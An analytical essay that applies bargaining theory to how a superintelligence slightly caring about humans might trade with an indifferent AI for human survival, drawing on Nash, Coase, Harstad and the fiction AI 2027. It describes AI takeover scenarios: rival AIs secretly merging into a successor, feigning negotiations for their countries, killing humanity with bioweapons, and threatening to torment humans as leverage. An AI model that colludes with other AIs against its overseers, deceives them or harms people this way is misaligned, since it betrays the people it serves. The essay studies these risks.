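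This works because A can offer resources that B also wants. In Nash's barter example, Bill had to give up his ball to get the pen, but with money he would have kept the ball and paid Jack in cash. Similarly, an A that could bargain only over what happens to humans might have to concede their lives to get something it wanted more. If it can offer galaxies instead, its weakness leaves it with fewer galaxies but doesn't have to affect humans.

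Linear caring at one in a million still brings humans nothing, whatever A's share.

| A's share *s* | Proportional caring | Satiable caring | Linear caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 10⁻⁶: Earth and far more | Earth preserved | nothing |
| 1/100 | 10⁻⁸: Earth and more | Earth preserved | nothing |
| 1/10,000 | 10⁻¹⁰: shelters or uploads | Earth preserved | nothing |

The column for satiable caring is the most hopeful, but it depends heavily on A valuing resources at a constant rate. Many agents care more about their first resources than their last. A rich person who might give $1,000 to save a stranger's dog might give much less after losing everything. If each doubling of A's resources is worth the same to it, its utility is logarithmic and it would give up a fixed fraction of whatever it had. Its willingness to pay would then be *k* × *s* instead of *k*. With a ten-thousandth of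 the universe, it would give up at most 10⁻¹⁰, and Earth would be lost, just as under proportional caring. Finnveden's suggestion of giving AIs diminishing returns to resources could therefore help humans if the caring AI is strong, but it makes a weak one less willing to give up resources for them.

An agreement can matter far more to humans than to A. If A fights B with a 1% chance of winning, humans have at most a 1% chance of protection, because B won't spare them if it wins. If A settles for 1% of the universe, it can protect them for certain. A's project may get the same amount on average either way. Tomasik compares this to insurance. He expects compromise to greatly benefit people who mainly want humanity to survive, since satisfying them takes so little on a cosmic scale. He also describes agents that would rather gamble, such as one that values a happy brain by the square of its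 size and so prefers a 50% chance of getting all the matter in the universe to a guarantee of half. If A valued its favourite project that way, it might choose war even though this left humans with a 99% chance of dying.

### One successor with a weighted goal

Suppose now that instead of dividing the universe, A and B build a successor to replace them both and give it a *merged utility function* that combines their goals. People on forums call this a value handshake. Since A is weak, they give its goals a weight *w* of less than one half.

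Take the case that looked best for humans, in which A's caring is satiable and both AIs value resources at a constant rate. A unit of resources spent on A's project adds *w* to the merged goal. A unit spent on B's project adds 1 − *w*, which is more, so the successor puts everything into B's project. If it protects humans, it takes *c* away from that project and loses *c*(1 − *w*). It gains *kw*, because A values protection at *k* and A's goals have weight *w*. It therefore protects humans only if

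*k* > *c*(1 − *w*)/*w*.

At *w* = 0.1, this requires *k* to be more than 9 times *c*. At *w* = 0.01, *k* has to be more than 99 times *c*, and at *w* = 0.001, more than 999 times. When the AIs divided resources instead, *k* only had to be more than *c*. An A willing to give up fifty times the resources needed to protect humans would save them if it owned a hundredth of the universe, but a successor that gave A's goals a hundredth of the weight would let them die.

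The difference comes from what the resources would otherwise be used for. When A owns its share, it gives up some of its own project to save humans, and it weighs both at full value. The successor has no share set aside for A, so whatever it spends on humans would otherwise have gone to B's project, which it weights 99 times as heavily as anything A wants.

A project's weight can therefore differ from the share it receives. A's project gets nothing whether *w* is 0.01 or 0.49. Critch and Russell give a small example of the same jump. Alice and Bob own a robot that will cut a cake for them, and each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If the robot maximises a fixed weighted sum of their values, it cuts the cake in half when Alice's weight is between a third and two thirds, and gives Bob the whole cake when her weight is below a third.

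A weight is easily mistaken for a share of resources. Tomasik represents a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser as arrows along different axes. He makes the paperclip maximiser's arrow twice as long because that maximiser has twice the power, adds the two arrows, and reads the result as two thirds of the resources for paperclips and one third for staples. That is a sensible division of resources, but a machine that valued each paperclip as much as two staples, and could make either from the same materials, would make only paperclips.

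A and B could avoid the problem by choosing the weights after they bargain. Suppose they first agree that A should have 1% of the universe, then look for weights under which a successor would be willing to carry out that division. Weights of 1 to 99 fail because the successor would give A's project nothing. Only equal weights work, because the successor can move a unit of resources from one project to the other without loss. Under equal weights, though, the successor is indifferent between all divisions, so the agreement has to specify the 1% separately. A's weakness then affects its share but not the weights, and the successor protects humans whenever *k* exceeds *c*.

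If A is competent, it would therefore refuse a fixed weight of 0.01 if it could get 1% of the universe by holding out. It might accept that weight if resources mattered less to it the more it had. When both AIs have logarithmic utility, a weight of 0.01 gives A's project 1% of the resources, and neither AI has a reason to object. Merging is then no worse for humans than dividing, but only because dividing has become almost as bad for them as merging was. The table shows how large *k* must be if A has 1% of the power.

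| How the AIs value resources | A owns a 1% share | The successor gives A's goals 1% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| at a constant rate | *k* above *c* | *k* above 99*c* |
| less as they get more (logarithmic) | *k* above about 100*c* | *k* above about 100*c* |

If *k* is a millionth and *c* is a billionth, humans would survive in all four cases. But published estimates of *c* span several orders of magnitude and nobody has measured *k*, so a factor of 100 could easily matter.

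### Whether AIs could merge

People cannot merge their goals, and it isn't obvious that AIs could. The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that AIs will coordinate far more easily than humans do, and merging is his main example. When two companies merge, the new company still employs people with their own interests, who have to be watched and paid. If two AIs replaced themselves with a successor built to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, no such conflicts would remain.

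One objection is that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to average. A modern AI is a neural network, and its goals, if it has any, are somewhere in billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read. Saying that two such systems could merge their utility functions may be no more informative than saying that two people could.

Dai replied that AIs would not necessarily have to write their goals down as formulas. They might find the parts of their networks that encode what they want and train a successor on a weighted average of the outputs, though they would still need to understand those parts well enough to bargain over the weights. He also expects AIs that improve themselves to develop a stable, explicit record of their values, because this would protect them from drift and manipulation and make agreements easier. Some AIs' goals may be too entangled with the rest of their minds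 to separate, but he asks why AIs with separable goals would not be almost as intelligent and outcompete them by merging. If none of this worked, two AIs could still negotiate and build a successor together in some looser way, which may be closest to how humans raise children.

These arguments make merging plausible for some future AIs, but none shows that it would be easy, and they contain some bad news for humans. Dai thinks AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, would find merging easier, which would give them an advantage. If Christiano is right that slight kindness would come from a messy mind with many loosely connected preferences, A would have more trouble than B working out what it wants. A's concern for humans, which is only a millionth of its total concern, might also get lost when its goals are extracted and rebuilt.

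The two AIs would also have to trust the handover. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, two rival superintelligences design the successor together and replace their old systems with it in stages, each monitoring the other. If one side breaks the agreement when the work is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own machines that already run the successor, as well as everything the other side has. *AI 2027* says nobody could design such a successor today, but predicts that it will be easy for anyone who has learned to give a superintelligence the goals they intend.

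They also mention a successor that is bound to obey a treaty. This could be much safer for humans than a weighted goal. A clause requiring it to leave Earth alone doesn't compete with B's project each time the successor makes a decision, so A would need enough influence to get the clause into the treaty but no weight afterwards.

### When the AIs disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree about probabilities. Critch and Russell give an example in which they disagree. A robot is about to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets a utility of 20. If it instead gives the whole cake, worth 30, to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, but no robot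 that keeps fixed weights on their interests can carry it out.

Critch and Russell prove that an efficient machine serving two parties has to shift its priorities as it learns. It starts with a weight for each party and multiplies each weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has since observed, so the party that predicted better gains influence. In effect, the two parties have bet on their predictions, even if they never thought of their agreement as a bet.

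For A and B, this can undo the protection that equal weights gave humans. Suppose both AIs value resources at a constant rate and their successor starts with equal weights. A is 90% sure that some claim about physics is true, and B is 90% sure that it is false. If B turns out to be right, B's weight becomes 9 times A's. The successor then gives everything to B's project and protects humans only if *k* is more than 9 times *c*. If *k* is a thousand times *c*, humans would survive A losing three independent bets of this kind, because B's weight would then be 729 times A's. After a fourth loss it would be 6,561 times A's, and the successor would let humans die.

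A would have agreed to all of this because it expected to win. It could have insured humans in case it lost all four bets, but A put the chance of that at only 1 in 10,000, while B put it at 66%. A would have had to accept terms based on B's estimate for protection that it thought humans would almost certainly never need.

Two superintelligences might not disagree like this for long. Tomasik expects very rational agents to resolve factual disputes easily, because each would treat the other's opinion as evidence and move towards it. Critch and Russell assume that the parties have already done this and still disagree, even though each knows exactly what the other believes, so their theorem applies to disagreements that survive discussion. If A were habitually overconfident and could not tell, humans could lose their protection because of disagreements about questions that had nothing to do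 with them.

### The deals in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* and a later story based on it contain three agreements between AIs. The agreements show how people who have thought hard about the subject expect an AI's bargaining power and its concern for humans to combine, though they are fiction and not evidence of what AIs would do.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, an American AI and a Chinese AI pretend to negotiate peace on behalf of their countries. They build a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits the goals of both. Both AIs are Bs, which do not care about humans, so human interests get no weight under any terms they agree to. Consensus-1 gives people about a year of luxury while it builds up its industry, then kills almost all of them with biological weapons once they get in its way. It keeps scans of their brains for possible study or revival.

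In the other ending, told in *AI 2027* as "The Deal", the American AI does serve its makers. It and its country are stronger than the Chinese AI and China, so it gets most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI gets the rest. The Chinese AI doesn't care much what happens to Earth, so it lets the American AI do almost anything there, and will even help replace the Chinese government in return for an extra few percent of resources. An AI that cares a great deal about people could agree to that, but one with a *k* of one in a million would refuse, because a few percent of everything is tens of thousands of times the most it would give up.

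*AI 2027* divides space roughly by power, as Tomasik would expect, but a follow-up story from early 2026, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, does not. In it, Elara-3, an AI that serves the United States, negotiates with Agent-4 and Deep-2, two AIs that don't care about humans. Shortly before the talks, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. By Tomasik's rule, they should get about a tenth of space between them. Instead they get three quarters, with 50% for Deep-2 and 25% for Agent-4, while Elara-3 keeps Earth and the remaining 25%.

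In the story, Elara-3 accepts for two reasons. Like the humans it represents, it would rather have a smaller share for certain than risk losing everything, and it hates the death and destruction that a war would bring. Its rivals know this and ask for more than their strength would justify. In Nash's terms, Elara-3's concern for people has made its fallback worse, so it gives up most of the universe.

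## Whether protection of humans can be bought and sold

Elara-3 in effect gave up most of the universe in exchange for Earth. A, which cares only slightly about humans, would never give up that much, but it may not have to. B would kill humans only to avoid losing the resources and time needed to spare them, so A could persuade B to let them live by making up that loss. If B loses *c* by sparing them and A would give up as much as *k*, then A giving B any amount between *c* and *k* leaves both AIs better off than if humans died.

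Suppose, as before, that *c* is a billionth of all resources, *k* is a millionth, A's caring is satiable, and both AIs value resources at a constant rate. Ord estimates that the reachable universe has 20 billion galaxies. B would then lose 20 galaxies by sparing humans, and A would hand over up to 20,000 to protect them.

### Who controls Earth

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) makes the classic argument that people will strike such bargains, using the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm. Adding a third steer to the herd would destroy another $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, keeping the third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, so keeping it means forgoing that money. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than $3. The law determines who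 pays whom, and the amount may depend on how shrewdly they bargain, but the herd is the same size in both cases.

By the same reasoning, humans survive whichever AI controls Earth. If B controls it, A gives B galaxies in exchange for leaving them alone. If A controls it, B would offer at most 20 galaxies to have them removed, and A would refuse. An important difference from Coase's example is that the farmer bargains over his own crops, whereas humans take no part in the deal between A and B. That deal depends only on B's loss and A's slight concern for humans, not on what humans would give to stay alive.

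Control of Earth makes a large difference to what A pays. Suppose B controls Earth and will kill everyone if the talks fail. If A pays *P* to save them, it gains *k* − *P* and B gains *P* − *c*. With equal bargaining power, Nash's solution makes these gains equal, so

*P* = (*k* + *c*)/2.

B receives 10,010 galaxies. Of these, 20 compensate B for sparing humans, and the other 9,990 are B's half of the surplus, which exists only because A cares about humans.

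A and B would probably settle this along with everything else, and the result is the same. Let *a* and *b* be the shares they would end up with if they fought, with humans dying in the war. An agreement that spares humans leaves 1 − *c* to divide. If A's share is *x*, equal gains mean that

*x* + *k* − *a* = (1 − *c* − *x*) − *b*,

and therefore

*x* = (1 + *a* − *b*)/2 − (*k* + *c*)/2.

The first term is the share A would get if it did not care about humans, so caring lowers its share by (*k* + *c*)/2.

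Now suppose A can protect humans even if the talks fail. Its fallback then improves from *a* to *a* + *k* − *c*, because A gains *k* from humans surviving and loses *c* by protecting them. When this replaces *a* on the left-hand side of the equation for equal gains, *k* cancels out, and A's share falls by only *c*.

| If the talks fail | A's share falls by | In galaxies | B's profit from A's caring |
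|---|---|---|---|
| B kills humans | (*k* + *c*)/2 | 10,010 | 9,990 |
| A protects them alone | *c* | 20 | none |

Humans survive in both cases and receive the same Earth. But when B can kill them, they die if the two AIs fail to reach a deal. If *k*, A's concern for humans, doubled, A would give B about twice as much and humans would get nothing extra.

A has to give up more galaxies if its bargaining position is weaker. If B can claim 99% of the surplus, A has to give B about 19,800 galaxies, which it would still do if it owned that many. If A owned only 2,000, B would do better to accept those than to kill humans and get nothing from A. A would have too little to save humans only if it owned fewer than 20 galaxies.

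### What a sale requires

Coase assumed that bargaining was costless and that the law had settled who was liable for what. Without that legal settlement, he wrote, there could be no market transactions to transfer rights. A and B have no court, so a right to Earth means the power to protect or destroy it. The right also has to cover more than the planet, because B could keep a promise never to touch Earth and still kill everyone by surrounding the Sun or by ruining the climate with industry nearby.

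A also has to be able to check that B is keeping its side of the deal. A wants living people, but B would be just as willing to supply edited copies of them or fake a convincing broadcast from an Earth with no people left. A could station its own machines on Earth to watch, but B might worry that they were there to prepare an attack.

Enforcement is difficult because the two sides deliver at very different times. B bears most of its loss in the first months or years, when it slows its industry to keep people alive. In return, A mainly gives up galaxies that neither AI will reach for millions of years. B therefore has to trust A for far longer than A has to trust B. After the early expansion, B would gain little by breaking its promise, since the Sun is only one star in 2 × 10²¹ and A could withhold galaxies in response. The greater danger for humans is that B doubts A's promise at the start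 and never agrees to wait. A could reduce that doubt by giving B some compensation in advance, such as factories or metal it already has.

A has to be able to give B a small enough amount. If they could adjust their border only in steps of a hundred-thousandth of the universe, the smallest possible transfer would be 200,000 galaxies, ten times the most A would give. They could get around this with a lottery, because AIs that value each additional galaxy equally would treat a 5% chance of handing over 200,000 galaxies as equal to handing over 10,000 for certain.

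B also needs some idea of how much A cares. Suppose B can make one final offer and thinks the most A would give is equally likely to be 20,000 galaxies or 100. If B asks for 100, it is sure to gain 80, but if it asks for nearly 20,000, it has a 50% chance of gaining almost that much. It will therefore ask for nearly 20,000, and half the time humans will die even though A would have given five times what sparing them requires. A can't solve this by saying that it cares very little, because an AI that cared a lot would say the same.

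### When B wants Earth more than A wants humans

B may have a particular use for Earth. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano gave the example of an AI that wants to turn Earth into a giant data centre. Suppose B would give 50,000 galaxies for that. A would give at most 20,000, so it cannot buy Earth from B.

Even if A controlled Earth, it would not keep it. B could offer 35,000 galaxies, halfway between the least A would accept and the most B would offer, and A would accept. Coase's result applies here as well, so humans die whichever AI controls Earth. A would sell because it values humans at only 20,000 galaxies, the same valuation that would have led it to buy them from a B with no special use for the planet.

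Impatience could raise B's offer much further. If B discounts the future by 1% a year and owns half the universe, a month's delay is as bad for it as losing about eight million galaxies. B would easily outbid A if clearing Earth saved B a month.

People might still survive if B wanted only the planet. A could trade for time to move them into a shelter, or for permission to scan their brains. B might agree to that in return for something modest, even if nothing A could offer would make it give up Earth.

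B might also want humans dead because they could build another superintelligence, as Soares warned. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the risks of advanced AI, replied that guarding humans would take little energy and that the guards could also run the human habitat.

If humans had a chance *q* of building something that took the universe from both AIs, the expected loss from sparing them would be *q* times 20 billion galaxies. The surplus from sparing them is just under 20,000 galaxies, so the trade still makes sense if *q* is below about one in a million. If Christiano is right that the chance could be kept well below one in a billion, the expected loss would be less than 20 galaxies.

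Both AIs would have to trust the guards, though. If the guards belonged to A, B might suspect them of letting humans build a new AI that took A's side. The two AIs could avoid this problem by designing the guards together, but that would require the kind of cooperation the deal was supposed to make possible.

### If A will not put a price on humans

An AI may treat human survival as a rule it won't break instead of something it would trade away for enough in return. The effect on the bargain depends on which rule it follows. The results below come from applying Nash's bargaining solution to assumed rules and are not published findings.

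Suppose A will do anything to keep humans from dying, and B can kill them if the talks fail. A then behaves as if *k* were unlimited, and B can take nearly everything A has. Humans survive, but A's devotion to them makes A easy to exploit, as it did Elara-3.

Now suppose that A only refuses to sign any agreement under which humans die, and does not mind what B does to them if there is no agreement. B can no longer demand resources from A in return for sparing humans, because their deaths would be no loss to A if the talks failed. Any agreement must still spare them. A and B divide what is left after protecting humans, which requires *c*, so each ends up with *c*/2 less than if A had no such rule. A loses 10 galaxies instead of 10,010. A's refusal works like a government's public promise in Muthoo's account of bargaining, which limits what the government can agree to.

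This rule prevents a deal if the AIs gain less than *c* by agreeing. That is unlikely if the alternative is a destructive war. A war that destroyed even a thousandth of everything would lose them 20 million galaxies, so they wouldn't fight one over 20. But if A and B can coexist almost as well without a treaty, B may refuse the deal, and nothing will then protect humans from it. A stricter rule, such as A insisting that Earth stay exactly as it is, makes failure more likely. B might also have a rule of its own that requires the planet's matter, and if the two rules conflict, no payment can resolve the dispute.

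A treaty's wording can also affect whether A signs it. An A that refuses to sign away human lives might still sign a treaty that gives B the solar system and does not mention humans. If A thinks it wrong to trade resources for human lives, it would refuse to give B even 21 galaxies to save people, and those people would die.

A rule against selling humans protects them best when the AI that cares about them gets a tempting offer to give them up. If an AI that doesn't care about them controls Earth and wants something modest in exchange for their safety, a tradeable preference works better. An AI could have both, refusing to sell humans but being willing to buy their safety.

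### Why a willing buyer may not pay

Even with one buyer, one seller and no hidden information, the sale may not happen. In *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (2013; final version in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, 2016), Harstad tried to explain why rich countries buy so little protection for tropical forests if they value the forests more than the owners gain by cutting them. Someone who wants a forest to stay standing already has what they want until the owner cuts it down, so they are in less of a hurry to pay than someone who has to buy a car to enjoy it.

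In Harstad's model, the buyer decides in each period whether to buy the forest at a price *P*. If the buyer doesn't, the owner decides whether to cut it, in which case the owner gains *C* and the buyer loses *E*. No predictable pair of strategies is stable. An owner who expects a sale soon will leave the forest standing, but then the buyer has no reason to buy. If the owner is certain to cut, the buyer will buy immediately, but then the owner would do better to wait for the sale.

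The equilibrium is therefore random. The buyer buys just often enough for the owner not to mind waiting, and the owner cuts just often enough for the buyer not to mind paying. If the periods are very short and the buyer can look after the forest as easily as the owner, the rates are

buying: *r* × *C*/(*P* − *C*)

cutting: *r* × *P*/(*E* − *P*)

where *r* is the rate at which both discount the future. The chance that the forest survives is the buying rate divided by the sum of the two.

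These formulas imply that greater concern for humans makes their position worse, because it raises the price. Let *C* be B's 20 galaxies, *E* be A's 20,000 and *P* be the equal-power price of 10,010. The chance that A buys humans before B kills them is then 0.2%. If A would pay at most 40 galaxies, twice what sparing them requires, the chance is 40%. B is more willing to wait for a larger payment, so A can put off paying for longer. When A's limit rises from 40 galaxies to 20,000, the rate at which B kills falls to about a third, but the rate at which A buys falls to about a thousandth.

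However, two of Harstad's assumptions fit A and B badly. One is that the buyer can stay out of negotiations. Harstad acknowledges that if the buyer couldn't, the buyer and seller would agree at once. A and B are already negotiating over the universe, so A can include protection for humans in the main treaty. Dividing the stars first and leaving Earth for later would be far more dangerous.

The model also assumes that the owner can cut the forest at any time for the same gain. But B gains from killing humans mainly by avoiding delay at the start of its expansion, so it has less to gain the longer it waits. And if B is about to boil the oceans, A can't put off buying protection. Harstad's one-period version, in which the owner must cut now or never, may be closer to this case, and in that version the buyer always buys protection.

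In this model, the owner gains from making the forest more profitable to cut, for example by building roads for loggers, but not from making it more valuable to the buyer. B would similarly have a reason to find profitable uses for Earth that it might never carry out, which is close to threatening humans.

If A leases protection instead of buying it, the same waiting game begins again each time a lease runs out, and in Harstad's model the owner eventually cuts the forest. The apparent advantage of leasing, for AIs that distrust each other, is that A would pay only as long as humans stayed alive. In the 2016 version of the model, leasing is better than buying only if the owner gains a lot by cutting and the buyer would find the forest expensive to protect, so A should buy if Shulman is right about the guards.

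### Several buyers and several sellers

Having more AIs that care about humans can make humans less safe, because each would prefer another to pay. In Harstad's model, adding buyers doesn't change the chance of a purchase at any moment, but it makes the owner cut faster, because each buyer is willing to pay only if the danger is greater. When *k* is twice *c*, a second caring AI lowers humans' chance of survival from 40% to 25%.

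Harstad considers that equilibrium unstable and expects a single buyer to end up paying the whole price. If the buyers differ only in how much they value the forest, the one who values it most will pay. Humans would then do only as well as they would with one caring AI. The problem is harder if none of the AIs cares enough to pay alone. Suppose three of them would each give 10 galaxies and B needs 20. Their combined 30 galaxies would be more than enough, but each has a reason to claim that it doesn't care and let the other two pay.

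In 2007, Ecuador offered to protect part of Yasuní National Park by leaving the oil beneath it in the ground if the rest of the world paid $3.6 billion. Americas Quarterly put the oil at 846 million barrels and the lost revenue at $7.2 billion, so Ecuador was asking for half. President Rafael Correa abandoned the plan in 2013, saying that the country had received only $13.3 million, or 0.37% of what it had asked for (AFP, 2013, *Ecuador dumps Amazon 'nature-for-oil' scheme*). PBS NewsHour's *Ecuador Pulls Plug on Innovative Cash-for-Conservation Plan in Amazon* (2013) gives a much larger figure, about $336 million raised. Mongabay (2013) described the $13 million as "actual cash", so most of the larger sum may have been promises. The United States, China and Japan contributed nothing.

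Leaving the oil in the ground would have kept an estimated 400 million tons of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere, and countries would have benefited whether or not they paid. Free-riding is therefore a natural explanation, but donors may also have doubted that Ecuador would keep its side of the bargain. Later events partly support that doubt. In 2023, Ecuadorians voted to stop drilling in the same block, and the Constitutional Court gave the government a year to do so. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the block still produced about 1.2 million barrels a month throughout 2025 and that the government had postponed closure until 2029. A Waorani leader told Mongabay (2026) that only 10 of the 247 wells had closed. The Tagaeri and Taromenane, who live in the park and avoid contact with outsiders, have the most to lose and took no part in the bargaining.

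Several sellers can be as much of a problem as several buyers. Suppose ten indifferent AIs can each make Earth uninhabitable. A needs all ten to agree, and each knows that the other nine agreements are useless without its own. If each demands 2,500 galaxies, A refuses the total of 25,000 and humans die, even though sparing them would take only 20. A could offer each AI 1,000 galaxies on condition that all ten accept. One might still hold out for more, unless the others were prepared to force it to accept. They would have reason to, because each would lose its 1,000 galaxies if the deal collapsed.

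Harstad examines a different case, in which several owners each have a forest and the buyer needs only one to survive. All but one of the owners cut their forests immediately, because they know the buyer will never pay for a second. Similarly, if several AIs each held part of the human population and A wanted only for humanity to continue, all but one of those AIs would kill the people they held. If A cared about each group separately, it would bargain for each, because one group's survival would not make the others worthless to it. Humans would be safer with an A that cares about people than with one that cares only about the species.

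### Buyers outside the negotiation

Someone outside the bargain could also buy protection for humans. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lists as possible buyers aliens whom the AIs might meet and beings elsewhere who might reward the AIs without ever meeting them. If B expected more than 20 galaxies from such a buyer, it would spare humans without any payment from A, even if none of the bargaining AIs cared about humans. Greenblatt accepts that most such beings may have better uses for their resources, but thinks a tiny fraction of these beings could be enough.

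Soares finds one version of this plausible, in which an AI scans human brains and later sells the scans to aliens. Storing the scans would take few resources, so the AI might do it on the chance of finding a buyer. But everyone would have died by then, and whether anyone lived again would depend on the buyer. A reader of Greenblatt's notes doubts that it would be enough for the aliens to be kind, and thinks they would have to be sad that humans in particular were gone, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for.

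Other proposals rely on *acausal trade*, in which parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do in return and act on that prediction. Some people hope that good decision theory (the theory of how rational agents should choose) would lead a superintelligence capable of such reasoning to spare humans, but Soares has argued that it would not. On his account, such an AI would cooperate only if this got it more of what it wanted, so the humans' decision to build it would have to depend on whether it would later repay them. People who cannot read an AI's mind would build it either way, so it would gain nothing by repaying them.

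Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, accepts much of this but proposes that other humans provide the reward. If humanity builds a safe superintelligence and goes on to own much of the universe, it could run many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. An AI that takes over one of these simulated worlds would get 10 real planets if it left people free on Earth, and at most a server to run on if it harmed them. An AI that takes over the real world cannot tell whether its world is simulated, so it may spare people in the hope of the reward. It has to commit to this early, before it becomes clever enough to find out.

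If *p* is the probability that the AI is in such a simulation, it expects to gain 10*p* planets and lose 1 − *p* planets by sparing humans, so it should spare them whenever *p* is above one in eleven. But Matolcsi counts only the loss of Earth. If keeping people alive also delayed the AI's expansion by a month, the AI would lose about thirty billion stars in the real world, and 10 planets would be far too small a reward.

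Future humans could offer more, but how much depends on how often they win. Suppose that humanity succeeds in a fraction *f* of possible worlds and AIs take over in the rest. To compensate AIs for losing *c* in every world they take over, the humans who win must give at least *c*(1 − *f*)/*f*. If *c* is 20 galaxies and *f* is a fifth, this is 80 galaxies, which they could easily spare. If *f* is less than about a billionth, they would not own enough to make up for the loss.

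Soares thinks *f* could be that small. Someone may reasonably give humanity a 20% chance of success without believing that it succeeds in 20% of the branches of a quantum multiverse, because the outcome may already be settled in nearly all of them. He calculates that if success required 75 coincidences, each with even odds, the survivors would struggle to buy the losers a single star. Matolcsi does not believe the odds are that bad. He also asks why only the worlds that branch off from the present should count, and not those that branched off 200 years ago.

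Soares also objected that the survivors would have to guess what an AI in another world wanted, which might be paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answers that in his version they would hand over planets for the AI to use as it liked. Soares also expected the survivors to prefer spending their resources on themselves. Matolcsi replies that they wouldn't all have to agree, since a few people could give planets from their own share, and he promises to do so himself. He would give the full 10 planets to an AI that left people alone on Earth, fewer the more people it killed in the takeover, and only 2 if it killed everyone and ran them as uploads.

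Soares and Matolcsi disagree most about what the AI would believe. Soares sees no particular reason for it to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans rather than, for example, skill in pursuing its own goals. Matolcsi thinks Earth's own descendants are the people most likely to simulate this moment in its history, and he published his promise partly so that AIs would read it. Either could be right, and an AI would have to decide early, before it could check. If there were several AIs, the offer would have to persuade every one able to destroy Earth.

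## Threats against humans as leverage

In the cases so far, B killed humans or asked A for compensation to spare them because B had something to gain from Earth. An AI with no use for the planet could still profit from A's concern by committing to harm humans unless A gives it something. The textbook chapter *Brinkmanship* defines a threat as a response rule under which the threatened action leaves both the threatener and its target worse off. By that definition, B makes a threat when it commits to harming humans even though doing so would leave it worse off, in the hope that A will give way. Taking Earth apart for a gain of 20 galaxies, or asking A for compensation to forgo that gain, does not count as a threat.

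### What B would have done anyway

If B demands that A hand over galaxies or see people die, B could be offering a trade or making a threat. To tell which, A has to know what B would do if A did not care about humans. If B would clear the planet anyway, it is offering a trade. If B would leave people alone, it is making a threat, since they are in danger only because A cares about them.

A cannot observe what B would have done, and B has a reason to claim that it always meant to use Earth. B also has less to gain from Earth the longer it waits, so the same demand could be an offer to trade at the start of B's expansion and a threat a century later.

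The kind of harm an AI proposes gives A better evidence of whether it is seeking leverage. People may die as a by-product of industry, but no industrial use of Earth requires keeping them alive and torturing them. An indifferent AI that proposes to torture humans is almost certainly doing it for leverage.

### Choosing the threats first

Nash's 1950 solution took the fallback as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended it to situations in which the parties can make threats. Each party first commits to an action it must take if the talks fail. These two commitments determine the disagreement point, and the parties settle on the Nash solution measured from there. Because they agree, neither carries out its threat, but the threats still affect how much each party gets.

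If A and B value resources at a constant rate, as before, A's share changes by half as much as the gap between their fallbacks. B can therefore increase its share by making A's fallback worse, even if its own fallback also gets worse, as long as A's gets worse by more.

Now suppose humans would survive if the talks failed, but B can commit itself to killing them in that event, at a cost of *t* to itself. The threat lowers A's fallback by *k* and B's by *t*, so it moves

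(*k* − *t*)/2

from A to B. B should make the threat only if *k* exceeds *t*. If *k* is a millionth of all resources, B gains at most half a millionth, or 10,000 galaxies, even if killing people costs it nothing. The same formula covers an ordinary sale if *t* is negative. When B would gain 20 galaxies by killing humans, *t* is minus 20 galaxies and the formula gives 10,010, which is the price that A paid in the previous section.

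A's slight caring gives B only slight leverage, because *k* is by definition the most that A would give up for human survival. Even with all the bargaining power, B could get no more than 20,000 galaxies, because A would let people die rather than give up more. But this limit applies only to a final settlement. If B could take the galaxies and repeat the threat, A might give in several times, so A would want the deal to require B to give up the means of harming humans.

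This all assumes that B would carry out the threat. Once the talks have failed, B would lose *t* by killing people and gain nothing, so an AI free to change its mind would probably leave them alone. Economists have long seen this as a problem with Nash's model. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, analysed one version in which the parties take turns making offers and another in which they cannot bind themselves to their threats. Without further assumptions, both versions gave results different from the standard ones. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcement is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts.

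Advanced AIs may also be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot, for example by changing their own values or handing decisions to a successor. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) starts from this possibility. If B can commit to carrying out a threat in this way, A has to take the threat seriously.

### Harm worse than death

An AI might care only slightly whether humans live but care much more that nobody tortures them. Many people feel similarly about animals. They accept the painless killing of a pig but would go to some trouble to stop a neighbour from tormenting one.

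Let *m* be the most that A would give up to prevent the torment of humans. If B threatens torment instead of death, *m* replaces *k* in the formula. If *m* is a thousandth of all resources and *k* is still a millionth, B's possible gain rises from 10,000 galaxies to 10 million. B would still use few resources, because Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans as uploads takes only about a fiftieth of a galaxy, and tormenting them need not take much more.

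The limit could rise further if A cares about every human mind, however it came to exist. B could then copy people and threaten the copies too, so *m* would grow with the number of minds B was willing to run. An AI that cares only about the people alive at the time of the takeover is much harder to exploit this way.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lists threats among the reasons an AI might actively want to harm humans, and thinks such threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. Overall, he thinks AIs are unlikely to want to harm people. He adds that the AI doing the harm might not be the one that made the threat, because another system could compensate it for carrying the threat out.

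### What humans stand to lose

If A yields, humans keep Earth and A has fewer galaxies. If A refuses and B backs down, humans also keep Earth. But if A refuses and B carries out a threat to torment humans, they end up worse off than if no AI had cared about them, because indifferent AIs would simply have killed them.

Suppose that, for the people concerned, death counts as 0, a good life on Earth as 1 and torment as −99. Let *r* be the overall chance that B ends up carrying out its threat, and suppose humans otherwise live well. On average they get

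(1 − *r*) − 99*r* = 1 − 100*r*.

Humans are better off with a caring AI only if the probability *r* is below 1%. This threshold depends heavily on how bad the torment is.

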